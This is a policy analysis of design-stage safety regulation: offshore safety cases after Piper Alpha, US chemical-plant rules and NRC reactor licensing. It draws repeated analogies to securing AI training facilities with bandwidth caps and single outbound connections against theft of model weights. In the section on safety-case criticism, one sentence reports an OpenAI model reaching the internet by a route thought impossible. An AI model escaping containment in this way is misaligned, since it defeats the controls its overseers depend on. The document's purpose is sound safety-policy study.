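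The United States has tried requiring refineries and chemical plants to study safer designs. The federal government has changed its position several times on whether they must do the study and whether they must adopt any safer designs they find.

### Piper Alpha and the Cullen inquiry

On July 6, 1988, gas condensate leaked from a pump on Piper Alpha, a platform in the British North Sea, and exploded. One shift had removed a safety valve for maintenance, and the next started the pump without knowing it was missing. The platform's fire walls could resist flames but not a blast. Many of the 167 people who died were waiting for rescue in the living quarters when smoke got in.

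Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and made 106 recommendations in 1990. Under the old system, an operator could follow detailed rules without working out what might destroy its own platform. Cullen wanted each operator to identify the major hazards and show in a safety case that it had them under control. The government also moved enforcement from the Department of Energy, which promoted oil production, to HSE. Operators of older platforms also needed an accepted safety case by November 1995.

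### From design notification to operation

The current rules, *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, require the operator of a planned production platform to send the regulator a design notification before submitting its field development plan. The operator must send it early enough to take account of the regulator's comments in both the design and the safety case.

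Britain's review of offshore platform designs is weaker than China's review of chemical plants, because the British regulator can comment on a design but does not approve it. The regulator must later accept the safety case before the platform can operate. By then the operator has spent most of the money, so refusing is a drastic step. An operator that ignored early criticism would still be taking a large risk.

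The rules also cover mobile installations such as drilling rigs. Oil & Gas UK's *Environmental Component of the Safety Case* explains that the owner must submit a safety case before bringing one into British waters to work. Being mobile therefore does not exempt an installation from the rules, whereas xAI hoped that using trailers would exempt its equipment from the rules it faced.

After accepting a safety case, the regulator must also accept any material change to it before the change takes effect. An AI facility under a similar rule would probably need fresh acceptance to connect a closed network to the outside or raise its bandwidth cap.

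Operators must also list the equipment that prevents or limits a major accident and have it verified by competent people who are not responsible for it. These verifiers check that the equipment is suitable and stays in good condition. The operator chooses them, which creates the same conflict of interest as with China's assessment firms, but their checks continue for the life of the platform.

### How a safety case handles gas in the living quarters

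After Piper Alpha, platforms had to have a temporary refuge, usually in the living quarters, where people can survive while they wait to escape. The table uses invented numbers to show how an operator might argue that gas will not overcome the people inside.

| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Gas from a leak drifts to the air intakes of the living quarters |
| Claim | People inside can shelter for an hour |
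| Design features | Gas detectors at the intakes, dampers that close the ducts, airtight doors |
| Required performance | Dampers close within 5 seconds; the closed refuge leaks no more than 0.1 air changes an hour |
| Test | A technician applies test gas to a detector and times the dampers, then pressurizes the refuge with a fan to measure leakage |

The leakage limit follows from the claim. Suppose the gas outside stays at a constant concentration and mixes evenly once inside. With n air changes an hour, the concentration inside reaches a fraction f of the concentration outside after

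t = −ln(1 − f) / n

hours. If people can tolerate a tenth of the outside concentration, a leakage of 0.1 air changes an hour gives them 63 minutes. Worn door seals that raise it to 0.5 would cut that to 13 minutes. If a damper sticks open and the fans keep running at 10 air changes an hour, they have 38 seconds.

A refuge built to be airtight stays that way only if someone keeps replacing the seals and testing the dampers. HSE gives its inspectors criteria for rating how well operators do this.

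A company could make a similar argument for a bandwidth cap. It might claim that copying the weights takes at least 185 days, and test this by trying to send data out faster than the cap allows. Unlike the SL5 Standard, a safety case would require the company to defend the cap and the frequency of testing to a regulator.

### The 2004 to 2007 inspections

HSE called its inspection project Key Programme 3, or KP3. HSE's *Analysis of inspection reports from Asset Integrity Key Programme 3* describes the scoring. Each inspection team had three people, usually two specialists from different fields and a regulatory inspector. The team rated each topic red for a major failing, amber for an isolated failure or incomplete system, and green for compliance. White meant the team had not tested the topic or had no evidence. Some topics had separate forms for visits to the company's offices and to the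 installation itself.

The plant was in poor physical condition at more than half of the sites, according to SHP's *Asset integrity remains a challenge for offshore industry* (2009). Inspectors also found backlogs of 26,000 hours of non-routine maintenance, about 14 years of work for one person. HSE warned that companies would face closure or prosecution if they did not improve (Oil & Gas Journal's *UK's HSE criticizes North Sea energy structure*).

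*3 year study concludes industry needs stronger focus on asset integrity*, a Drilling Contractor article by Taf Powell of the International Regulators' Forum, compares types of installation. Mobile drilling units did better than fixed platforms, which did better than floating production vessels, though the sample included only 10 mobile units. The mobile units were no better than the rest at maintaining safety-critical equipment. The worst concerns included the refuge's ventilation and doors, and the deluge system, which sprays water on a fire. Powell points out that these were all key issues at the time of Piper Alpha.

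The installations needed accepted safety cases and independent verifiers, yet some of the equipment that protects people in a refuge was in bad condition. Offshore's *Operators rebuked over safety procedures* (2007) reports that many senior managers made too little use of the data they had on the state of their equipment, or gave maintenance too low a priority, so lack of information does not seem to have been the main reason. In some companies standards had slipped after oil prices fell and had not recovered. Shortages of skilled staff and long waits for parts slowed repairs.

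HSE targeted its inspections, so the sample may have overrepresented troubled installations. Judith Hackitt, who chaired the Health and Safety Commission, also found wide variation, including within companies (Occupational Health & Safety's *Three-Year Probe of UK Offshore Industry Finds Problems* (2007)). The results therefore do not show that most operators neglected everything, but they do show that an operator can comply on paper, with an accepted safety case, and still fail to maintain its installation in operation.

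Publicity and further checks seem to have helped. On the twentieth anniversary of Piper Alpha, the responsible minister asked HSE to review the industry's progress. SHP reports that the review, published in July 2009, found good progress in improving the plant but called for more work to maintain it. HSE ran another inspection program from 2011 to 2013, this time on aging installations.

### Injuries, leaks and disasters

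Major injuries offshore fell from 75 in 1998/9 to 45 in 2007/8, according to HSE figures reported by Offshore Technology. The fall is weak evidence about the risk of another Piper Alpha, because KP3 inspectors found neglected refuges and deluge systems during the same period. One explanation in the article is that companies concentrated on everyday hazards, such as falls on stairs, and gave less attention to major accidents. The figures are also raw counts, so fewer hours of work offshore would lower them even if the work were no safer.

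Leaks of oil and gas (hydrocarbon releases) are a better warning sign because each one could ignite. HSE investigated every release reported in 2000 and 2001. But its database of releases began only in 1992, as the safety case rules were being introduced, so no comparable figures exist from before them. Operators also report the leaks themselves, so a rising count could mean either worse equipment or more honest reporting.

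No British platform has since had a disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the new rules work. Suppose, for illustration, that such disasters happened on average once every 20 years under the old system. The chance of seeing none from 1993 to 2026 would be about 19 percent even if the new rules had achieved nothing. Better technology and changes in the number of platforms would also affect the risk.

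### The criticism that safety cases are written to pass

An operator that writes a safety case knows from the start that it has to conclude the system is safe. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that this encourages people to collect evidence in favor of a system and overlook evidence against it. She recommended that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe instead.

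The best-known example of a safety case that missed a fatal hazard comes from the Nimrod, a British military patrol plane. Contractors and officials had completed a safety case for the fleet before one of the planes caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the contractors and officials had missed the hazard that caused the fire. They had treated the work largely as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe.

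OpenAI's safety case failed in a similar way in September 2026, when a model reached the internet by a route the company had assumed was impossible.

Regulators reply that operators are supposed to keep revising a safety case throughout an installation's life, even after it has been accepted. OEUK's *Guidance on whether a change constitutes a material change* quotes official guidance that safety cases should be "living" documents. HSE also inspects the installation itself, not just the document, and KP3 is a good example of why it has to. This is a reasonable defense, but it implies that the inspections deserve much of the credit for safety that the document would otherwise get.

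Researchers who support safety cases accept much of the criticism. In 2008, Tim Kelly of the University of York described several bad habits, including safety cases that are written to get approval and then left unused. He blamed poor practice rather than the method. Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep safety cases, but he wanted them to be shorter and written by the people who run the system.

Neither side has a controlled comparison, because Britain introduced safety cases across the whole offshore industry. The most useful lesson for AI facilities is that reviewers need the right to test the claims in a safety case. A reviewer who only read the document could have accepted the refuge calculation above while the refuge's doors were leaking.

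### Contra Costa County's Industrial Safety Ordinance

Contra Costa County, on San Francisco Bay, had four oil refineries and many smaller chemical plants when Sawyer (2010), a county official, testified to the US Senate. In the 1990s the county averaged one accident a year that killed workers or had a major effect on the community. It adopted the Industrial Safety Ordinance in December 1998, after talks with companies, unions, environmental groups and residents (Contra Costa Health, 2024).

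Under the ordinance, plants are to consider inherently safer design, which removes a hazard instead of controlling it, and adopt it as far as feasible. The ordinance applies to refineries and chemical plants with at least one process in the most heavily regulated class under the EPA's Risk Management Program, the federal program for preventing chemical accidents. Contra Costa Health Services counts six plants under the county's ordinance and two under a matching one in the city of Richmond. Six full-time county engineers cover these plants and others under a state program, and they audit each plant at least every three years (Contra Costa Health's *California Accidental Release Prevention (CalARP) Program*). A regulator of AI facilities would also have few sites and could give each similar attention.

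Even this level of attention did not prevent a serious accident. In August 2012 a corroded pipe failed at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, and the escaping vapor engulfed 19 employees, who narrowly avoided serious injury. About 15,000 people sought medical treatment over the following weeks. *Status Change Summary Contra Costa County (Chevron R06)*, published by the CSB, the federal board that investigates chemical accidents, reports a serious gap in the city's and county's oversight of this kind of corrosion. Using a more resistant steel would have been a simple way to make the design safer.

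The board recommended requiring companies to analyze safer systems before building a new process, rebuilding a unit or making significant repairs, as well as during hazard reviews (CSB's *Status Change Summary Contra Costa County (Chevron R07)*). Companies would then consider safer systems at the design stage and again whenever work on the plant made a change easier. The county amended its ordinance in 2014 to reflect the recommendations and also began requiring plants to report process safety indicators.

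It is hard to tell how much the ordinance has reduced accidents. A long period without serious accidents would be good evidence of improvement. If the rate had stayed at one serious accident a year, the chance of a single year without one would be 37 percent, but the chance of five in a row would be less than 1 percent. However, the county's annual reports count "Major Chemical Accidents or Releases", which is not the measure Sawyer used for the 1990s, and there appears to be no good before-and-after comparison that uses a single definition.

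Even a clear fall in accidents could have several causes. The county acted after a bad decade, so some improvement was likely anyway. The federal government introduced a process safety standard for workplaces in 1992, and the EPA's Risk Management Program took effect in 1999, just after the ordinance. A simple count also leaves out how severe each accident was. The 2012 fire counts as one accident, but it sent thousands of people to the doctor.

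### The EPA's rule on safer technology

In March 2024 the EPA adopted a national rule with a similar purpose. It requires companies to examine inherently safer options, as well as passive measures such as blast walls, active measures such as alarms, and procedural measures such as limits on how full a tank may be. The EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), proposed in February 2026, would withdraw most of these duties.

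| Duty | 2024 rule | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Study safer options | Refinery and chemical processes in the most heavily regulated class | Only new processes in that class, in any industry |
| Assess whether inherently safer options are practicable | 662 plants in three groups | No one |
| Adopt at least one measure | The same 662 plants, where practicable | No one |

The three groups are refineries and chemical plants within a mile of another such plant, refineries that use hydrofluoric acid in a process called alkylation, and plants that have had a reportable accident since their last hazard review. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *EPA Finalizes Critical Chemical Disaster Prevention Rules* reports that roughly 11 percent of regulated facilities must do the basic study. The 662 plants are about 6 percent of regulated facilities.

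The requirement to adopt safer measures was the most disputed part of the rule. Sidley's *Environmental Update* (2024) calls it a reversal of the agency's position in its proposal and several earlier rules. A plant must adopt at least one passive measure, an inherently safer measure, or a combination of active and procedural measures that reduces risk at least as much as a passive measure would. A refinery could therefore keep using hydrofluoric acid if it built a barrier.

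A company may consider cost when deciding whether a measure is practicable, but may not reject it solely for economic reasons, according to Trinity Consultants' *EPA Proposes Update to Risk Management Program (RMP) Rule*. This is stricter than the cost test in US air permits.

### Do the benefits justify the cost?

The EPA estimates that the three duties would cost the 662 plants $208.9 million a year, or about $316,000 each. Accidents at these plants caused an average of $277.6 million of measured damage a year from 2014 to 2023. To pay for itself, the rule would have to prevent

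208.9 / 277.6 = 75 percent

of that damage. The agency now says it knows of no data suggesting even a 50 percent reduction.

The calculation is fair, but the damage figure excludes some harms, and a ten-year average depends heavily on whether a very rare disaster occurred in those years. One more accident costing $2.8 billion would have doubled the total and reduced the break-even point to 38 percent.

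The EPA also argues that most of the plants manage their risks well, because 72 percent had no reportable accident from 2019 to 2023. Among 43 refineries with hydrofluoric acid alkylation, six accounted for 89 percent of the measured damage over ten years. But large accidents are rare, so a few refineries would account for most of the damage even if all 43 were equally dangerous. For the same reason, five years without a reportable accident is weak evidence that a plant is safe.

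Other figures in the same proposal support the choice of plants. Over ten years, the 662 plants had 91 accidents with offsite effects, while the nearly 11,000 other plants had 244. The 662 therefore had about six times as many such accidents per plant, partly because a past accident is one of the ways a plant gets into the group.

Accident totals do not show whether the analysis works. The proposal reports that accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, but it applies these numbers to all regulated plants in one passage and only to the most heavily regulated class in another. Either way, the fall came before any company had to comply with the 2024 rule. It suggests that conditions were improving without the rule, but it does not show what the rule would add.

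Comparisons between states have provided little evidence on whether such requirements reduce accidents. In 2019 the EPA found that places with similar requirements did not have lower accident rates than the country as a whole. In 2022 it decided that New Jersey, a main example, had too few accidents in the relevant industries, zero to two a year, to support any conclusion. The later reading seems right, but it leaves the EPA without evidence that the requirements either work or fail.

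Another objection is that a safer design can move the risk elsewhere, because a substitute chemical or redesigned process may bring hazards that the company does not understand. Replacing or modifying a hydrofluoric acid unit can also cost between $50 million and $900 million. Both problems are smaller before construction, which supports the EPA's decision to keep the study for new processes.

The proposal would make the study a design-stage requirement, but it would only require companies to consider safer designs. A company could identify one, reject it as too expensive and still comply. For existing plants, the EPA would rely on enforcement, in which it can demand safer technology from operators with poor safety programs. It would mostly find those operators after they had accidents, which is too late when the first accident could be a catastrophe. Acting after a theft of model weights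 would also be too late, since nobody can recover every copy.

### Where the federal rule stands

The 2024 rule is still in force, but companies have until May 10, 2027, to comply with its main duties. A court paused a challenge to the rule in March 2025 while the EPA reconsidered it (Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*). The EPA extended the comment period on its proposed revisions to May 11, 2026 (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Proposed to Revise Its Accidental Release Prevention Requirements*, 2026). Spencer Fane expected a final rule later that year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*). In late September, Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposes the revisions, still described them as a proposal (*Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*), and the EPA does not appear to have issued a final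 version by early December.

This is the second time the duty has faced repeal. The EPA first required the study in January 2017, dropped it in 2019 and restored it in 2024 along with a duty to adopt a measure. No plant has yet reached a federal deadline for adopting a measure. A refinery manager who had prepared early, in 2017, would have wasted at least some of the effort, and waiting has so far been cheaper.

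The proposal could also encourage companies to rush. As drafted, the study would apply to new processes that start operating three years after the final rule takes effect. A company close to that date could avoid the study by finishing sooner, which is the usual problem with grandfathering.

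## Nuclear power stations

Builders of US nuclear reactors have much less freedom than refinery owners. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approves the design before construction, inspects the site during construction, and decides whether the finished plant matches the design before the owner may load fuel. This is probably the most demanding design-stage regime in any industry. But only two reactors, Units 3 and 4 at Vogtle in Georgia, have completed it in its modern form. More than 90 others run on licenses issued under older rules, and the NRC has had far more trouble getting new protections added to those reactors.

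### From a certified design to fuel loading

Owners of older plants got a construction permit for a preliminary design, then applied for an operating license when the plant was largely built. A dispute could therefore surface after the owner had spent most of the money. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost roughly $6 billion and never ran commercially, mainly because local governments refused to take part in evacuation planning.

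Rules from 1989 let developers settle safety questions about a design earlier. A reactor manufacturer can ask the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to certify a standard design, which the agency does by issuing a regulation after a technical review and public comment. A buyer can then use the design without reopening issues the review settled. The buyer applies for a combined license to build the plant and, if the finished plant passes its checks, to operate it. The new units at the Vogtle plant use Westinghouse's AP1000 design. The NRC first certified the design in 2006, approved an amended version in 2011, and issued the units' combined licenses in February 2012.

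Those checks are a list of inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria, or ITAAC. Each Vogtle unit had about 400. NRC's *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Units 3 and 4* (2021) calls them "necessary and sufficient" to give reasonable assurance that the owner has built the plant as licensed and will run it that way. The word "sufficient" protects the owner by preventing officials from adding conditions to the list at the last minute just because they would have preferred a different design.

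One of these items concerns electrical cables. A reactor has several duplicate sets of safety equipment, called divisions, so that if one fails, another can shut the plant down. The duplicates are of little use if a single fire can burn through the cables of all of them.

| Part of the item | What it contains, in substance |
|---|---|
| Design commitment | Cables of different safety divisions run apart from each other and from ordinary cables |
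| Inspection | Someone examines the cable routes as installed |
| Acceptance criterion | The distances match the minimum spacing set for that part of the plant |

The item then goes through these steps:

1. The owner inspects the cables and corrects any faults.
2. The owner notifies the NRC that the criterion is met. The notice must contain enough information to demonstrate this, according to the regulations on eCFR, the government's online code.
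3. NRC staff review the notice. Their inspectors also examine some of the work themselves.
4. If something later undermines the result, the owner has to report it. The NRC added duties of this kind in NRC's *Requirements for Maintenance of Inspections, Tests, Analyses, and Acceptance Criteria* (2012).
5. The owner announces its fuel-loading date at least 270 days ahead, and members of the public can ask for a hearing. For any item still open 225 days ahead, the owner must explain how it will finish, as NRC's *Inspections, Tests, Analyses, and Acceptance Criteria (ITAAC)* sets out.
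6. The owner reports that every item is complete, and the NRC decides whether it agrees. Only then may fuel go in.

The owner may keep building at its own risk until that last step. The process therefore has one hold point for the design, one for the finished plant, and relatively few compulsory stops between them.

The format would suit an AI training facility. For a bandwidth cap, the commitment might be that data can leave the hall by only one route. Inspectors would trace every cable that crosses the wall, and the criterion would be that they find only one outbound connection and that it passes through the cap.

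### The cables at Vogtle Unit 3

Southern Nuclear, which was building the Vogtle units, had trouble meeting the cable commitment. In July 2020 it found badly fitted nuts on the racks that hold Unit 3's emergency batteries. In November and December its staff filed 57 reports of cables that were too close together. It stopped the work in March 2021, and the NRC sent a special inspection team in June.

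The inspectors found that Southern Nuclear had been slow to identify and correct poor cable separation and widespread faults in the earthquake supports. Inside some switchgear cabinets, workers had not kept the required one inch between safety cables and ordinary ones. They had also installed some cable trays and conduits differently from the drawings. The NRC's preliminary ratings of safety significance ranged from very low to "low to moderate".

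In 26 cases, Southern Nuclear's own quality inspectors had reviewed the final installation and missed the faults. In its analysis, the company blamed a culture in which people neither followed nor enforced standards. Staff had also treated faults on the battery racks as unfinished work and corrected them without filing reports, so managers could not see how often the same mistakes recurred.

Teams had to repair work that was already installed, though the plant had not yet opened. They went through the containment and auxiliary buildings room by room, putting up scaffolding and removing cable tray covers. They fitted clamps to hold cables apart and wrapped some in insulating tape. In July 2021 the company extended the search to wiring inside panels and cabinets. The NRC's team also found incorrectly installed nuts at Unit 4, where crews were supposed to be applying lessons from mistakes at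 Unit 3.

In November 2021 the NRC made two of the findings final and increased its oversight of Unit 3. Georgia Power, the main owner, did not expect the extra oversight to affect the schedule or cost, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. ENR's *NRC Cites Vogtle Safety Violations as Georgia Power Projects Construction Delays* reports that the company had postponed both units by several months around the time the preliminary findings came out. Unit 3 loaded fuel in October 2022 and entered commercial service in July 2023, about seven years late. The cable repairs caused only a small part of that delay, and it is unclear how many months they added.

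Utility Dive (2021) quotes the NRC as saying that the faults, if left uncorrected, would have prevented the plant from operating within the regulations. The faults posed no added risk to the public because the reactor contained no fuel. The equivalent at an AI facility would be finding a stray network connection before the model weights arrive.

Southern Nuclear found many of the faults itself, so the NRC's inspectors deserve only some of the credit. But the company had a strong reason to look, because it knew it could not load fuel until it had shown that the cables were far enough apart.

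### Browns Ferry and forty years of fire rules

The concern about cable spacing goes back to March 22, 1975, when a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks around cables passing through a wall. The flame set fire to the foam seal. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables, but no radiation escaped. Unit 1 lost its emergency core cooling systems because cables for main and backup equipment ran close together, and operators had to use a pump intended for another purpose to keep the core covered with water.

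In 1980 the NRC issued a rule for plants that were already running. Where cables for duplicate shutdown equipment shared a fire area, owners could protect one set in any of three ways:

- a barrier that resists fire for three hours
- 20 feet of space free of combustible material, with fire detectors and automatic suppression
- a one-hour barrier, also with detectors and automatic suppression

Leaving 20 feet between cable routes is easy when a plant is still being designed, but many existing plants did not have the space, so their owners asked for exemptions. Other owners planned to send a worker to turn a valve by hand if a fire disabled its controls. Some wrapped their cables in Thermo-Lag, a material that failed well before its rated time in tests in the early 1990s. Many plants then relied on fire watches, in which people patrol the affected areas, as an interim measure that could last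 for years.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the results in June 2008. It counted 125 fires at 54 of the country's 65 nuclear sites from 1995 through 2007, or about ten a year. The NRC considered all of them to have limited safety significance, and no fire since Browns Ferry had threatened a reactor's ability to shut down safely. But the GAO found that the NRC had not resolved long-standing problems with manual actions, interim measures, cable wraps and short circuits that could set off several pieces of equipment at once. The NRC also had no central database of exemptions or of long-running interim measures, so 27 years after the rule took effect it could not readily tell how well the industry was complying.

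Encouragingly, US reactors had no other fire like the one at Browns Ferry in the roughly 3,000 reactor-years they accumulated between 1975 and 2008. If such fires happened on average once every 1,000 reactor-years, the chance of seeing none in that time would be about 5 percent, so the true rate was probably lower. Cable separation may have helped, but so may better seals, better training and a ban on candles.

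Since 2004 the NRC has offered owners an alternative to the old rule, under which they can model how fires would start and spread, estimate the effect on the risk of core damage, and concentrate on the places that matter most. By April 2008, owners of 46 reactors at 29 sites planned to switch, and Browns Ferry received approval in 2015, 40 years after its fire. Supporters argue that a missing 20-foot gap sometimes makes little difference and that the modeling can reveal dangers the old rule didn't cover. Critics reply that the results depend on uncertain assumptions, and that the switch let some plants escape a rule they had never fully met. Both points seem right. A plant can be safer under the alternative than under the old rule with many exemptions, but compliance will be much harder for outsiders to check than the width of a gap.

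Exemptions are now slightly easier to process. According to National Law Review's *NRC Amends and Expands NEPA Categorical Exclusions for Routine Licensing Actions*, fire protection exemptions have generally not needed an environmental assessment since April 29, 2026. The fire rules have not changed. A regulator of AI facilities could avoid the NRC's gap in oversight with little effort by recording every exemption and interim measure in one place, each with an expiry date.

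### The backfit rule

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC gave priority to safety at existing reactors and held their owners to stricter standards. Owners complained that the emphasis on detailed rules distracted from more important safety problems, according to the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026). Under the backfit rule, whose present form dates largely from 1988, the NRC must generally show that a new requirement for an existing plant would substantially increase protection and that the increase justifies the cost.

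The NRC does not apply a cost test when it considers a measure necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, the minimum that the law requires, or when a plant is breaking an existing rule. Disputes over new measures are therefore often about whether one of these exceptions applies.

The main part of the calculation is simple. Let Δ be the reduction in the yearly chance of a severe accident, D the total radiation dose the public would receive, T the plant's remaining years and v the value of avoiding one unit of dose. The benefit is

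Δ × D × T × v

In a hypothetical case, a safety measure lowers the yearly chance of an accident by one in 100,000, and an accident would give the public a total dose of 5 million person-rem. (A person-rem is one rem of radiation received by one person.) At $5,000 per person-rem, close to the value the NRC uses, the measure's benefit is $250,000 a year. Over the 20 years an old plant has left, the benefit is $5 million, so a $15 million retrofit fails the test. Over the 60 years a new plant will run, the benefit is $15 million, so the measure passes if it costs $2 million at the design stage. A full analysis would add property damage and discount future benefits, which would narrow the gap between the two plants.

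After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recommended that 31 older boiling-water reactors have filters on the vents that relieve pressure in an accident. The benefits the staff could quantify were smaller than the cost, so they based the recommendation partly on benefits they could not quantify. The commissioners ordered stronger vents but decided in 2015 not to require filters.

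The argument for the backfit rule is that it stops regulators from repeatedly requiring small improvements that plant owners can't plan for. However, its test works best for dangers that engineers can estimate. Nobody can reliably estimate the yearly chance that a state will steal a company's model weights, so a regulator applying the same test could struggle to justify almost any retrofit at an existing AI site.

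### Aircraft impact: a rule for new designs only

In 2009, eight years after the September 11 attacks, the NRC required applicants for new reactors to assess what would happen if a large airliner hit the plant. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Moves to (Again) Sunset Aircraft Impact Assessment Rule* (2026) explains that the assessment covers core cooling, the containment building, and the cooling and integrity of the spent fuel pool. The aim is for the design to limit the damage, with less need for operators to act. Westinghouse redesigned the AP1000's shield building partly for this reason.

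Existing plants must prepare strategies for coping with the loss of large areas of the plant to explosions and fire, but they did not have to rebuild anything. The NRC requires these strategies because it considers them necessary for adequate protection, whereas it classed the 2009 rule as going beyond that.

The aircraft-impact rule appears to have applied to only two of the roughly 95 operating US reactors, both at Vogtle. If every reactor would otherwise carry the same risk from aircraft, eliminating that risk at these two would lower the national total by about 2 percent. A strict design-stage rule can leave nearly all the danger in place when owners build few new facilities and keep old ones for decades. AI companies are building much faster, so a rule for new training facilities would probably cover most of their computing capacity within years. Until then, thieves could still target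 the older sites.

Under the NRC's *The Sunset Rule* (2026), even this rule lapses on April 8, 2027, unless the agency extends it, which it can do for up to five years at a time. The NRC has promised to do a full cost-benefit analysis and invite public comment before it decides.

The NRC argues that other rules make applicants consider aircraft, that airport and cockpit security has improved, and that its 2009 cost estimate is out of date. That estimate was based on large reactors with strong containment buildings, which already provide much of the protection. Some newer designs may not need such a building to contain radioactive material, so protecting them from aircraft would cost much more. The NRC acknowledges that these designs may have less inherent protection, but says that safer cooling systems and smaller sites partly make up for this.

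Critics, including two state agencies, object that the duty to plan for fires and explosions concerns the response after an impact and does not shape the original design. Their objection has merit, and the NRC accepts that the two rules have somewhat different objectives. The higher cost is also a weak argument on its own, because the designs that cost most to protect may be those with the thinnest walls. Whether those designs need the protection depends on how much radiation an impact could release.

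Under the rule, applicants describe the protective features to the NRC but do not have to submit the assessment itself. In 2009 the commission considered its goal "achieved" once the features were in the design. If the rule lapses, certain owners will be able to alter those features under the general procedure for plant changes, which still requires a safety evaluation but does not apply the rule's criteria.

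### Did regulation make reactors too expensive?

Vogtle's two new units cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate of about $14 billion. Opponents of design-stage rules for AI could cite this overrun and predict that safety approvals would make new facilities too expensive to build.

The energy economist Charles Komanoff found in *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981) that US reactors completed in 1978 cost 142 percent more per kilowatt, after inflation, than those completed in 1971. He attributed much of the increase to safety requirements that tightened as the industry grew. But he used the industry's size as a proxy for regulation, so his estimate of regulatory costs could include other costs that rose over the same period.

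*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that costs rose sharply in the United States, particularly for reactors under construction at the time of Three Mile Island, but fell in South Korea. Rising costs are therefore not inevitable. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler replied in 2017 that the study excluded interest during construction, which is a large expense when a project takes a decade. The comparison also can't separate the effect of regulation from the effect of South Korea's practice of building the same design repeatedly.

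*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributes more than half of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs, such as engineering services and supervision. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled from 1976 to 2017, and safety regulation explained only part of the increase. Workers on recent projects were up to 13 times less productive than the industry expected. Critics of the NRC can reply that regulation causes some of the soft costs, because redrawing plans for a regulator counts as an engineering service.

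Regulation almost certainly made US reactors more expensive, but nobody has convincingly measured by how much. The costliest rules were probably those that changed during construction. This favors settling requirements early, which a design-stage rule can do if the regulator does not change them later. The cable repairs at Vogtle, by contrast, were needed because the builder failed to follow a requirement that had not changed.

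### What the reforms of 2025 and 2026 change

President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 directed the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. The table lists the most relevant resulting rule changes, with expected dates from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

| Subject | Status in early December 2026 | Main effect |
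|---|---|---|
| Licensing based on risk (Part 53) | Final since March | Optional route in which a risk assessment largely determines the safety requirements |
| Data from federal test reactors | Finalized in October | Applicants can reuse test results, but the NRC still reviews the commercial design |
| Contested hearings | Final; applies to cases announced from December 3 | Stricter deadlines for decisions |
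| Construction and design changes | Proposed in July; final rule expected by February 2027 | Earlier building work and fewer changes ordered by the NRC |
| Small, low-risk reactors | Proposed in May; final rule expected in January 2027 | Faster licensing for reactors that meet limits on fuel and accident dose |
| New demands on existing plants | Proposed in September; final rule expected in March 2027 | Revised procedure for imposing them |

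The NRC's July proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, matters most for design-stage checks. It would let a developer start some construction as soon as the NRC accepted its application for review. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) explains that parts whose construction could affect safety would still need approval first. The EPA similarly plans to let data center developers put up shells before they have an air permit, but the NRC's proposal would determine which parts can be built early by their role in safety.

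The proposal would also make it harder for the NRC to order changes to a certified design, because "increased standardization" would no longer be a sufficient reason. Owners would have more freedom to depart from the design. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the agency cites Vogtle, where some changes that needed its approval "may not have been important to safety". Vogtle is a reasonable example to cite here, but it gives less support to the proposal's changes to quality assurance, which would offer qualifying applicants simpler criteria and end the NRC's oversight of some suppliers. Quality inspectors there missed faults even under the stricter criteria.

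None of the proposal's main provisions would remove the check before fuel loading. The new hearing deadlines do not apply to cases about whether a finished plant may start operating under a combined license, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

The NRC estimates that the July proposal would save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion in total, or $802 million at a 7 percent discount rate. The larger figure is about 6 percent of the cost of Vogtle's two units, so these rules are probably not the main reason reactors are so expensive. The estimate may, however, leave out some of the benefit of finishing plants sooner.

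The NRC's proposal for small reactors, described in National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*, adjusts the rules to the possible harm. A reactor would qualify if it held no more than 10 metric tons of nuclear material and an accident would expose someone at the site boundary to no more than 1 rem. The NRC would also consider whether the design uses built-in features, where possible, to deal with security threats. A regulator could similarly sort AI facilities by the models they are meant to hold.

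The July proposal would extend license renewals from 20 years to 40, so existing plants whose designs predate the newer rules could stay in service for decades longer. But a longer remaining life raises the calculated benefit of a retrofit. In the earlier example, the measure's benefit for an old plant with 40 years left would be $10 million, double the previous figure but still less than the $15 million cost. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) lists, among the September proposals, a change to how the NRC sets new requirements for existing facilities. This probably means revising the backfit rule, which could affect old reactors more than anything in the July package.

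The NRC has also approved the largest revision of its inspection program for operating reactors since 2000, according to Morgan Lewis. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that "very senior" people had left the agency and that interns and fellows would replace them, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The White House's 2027 budget plan would cut nearly 200 more full-time jobs. A junior inspector can measure the gap between two cables, but judging whether a company's risk assessment justifies a smaller gap takes much more experience.

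## Power stations built ready for carbon capture

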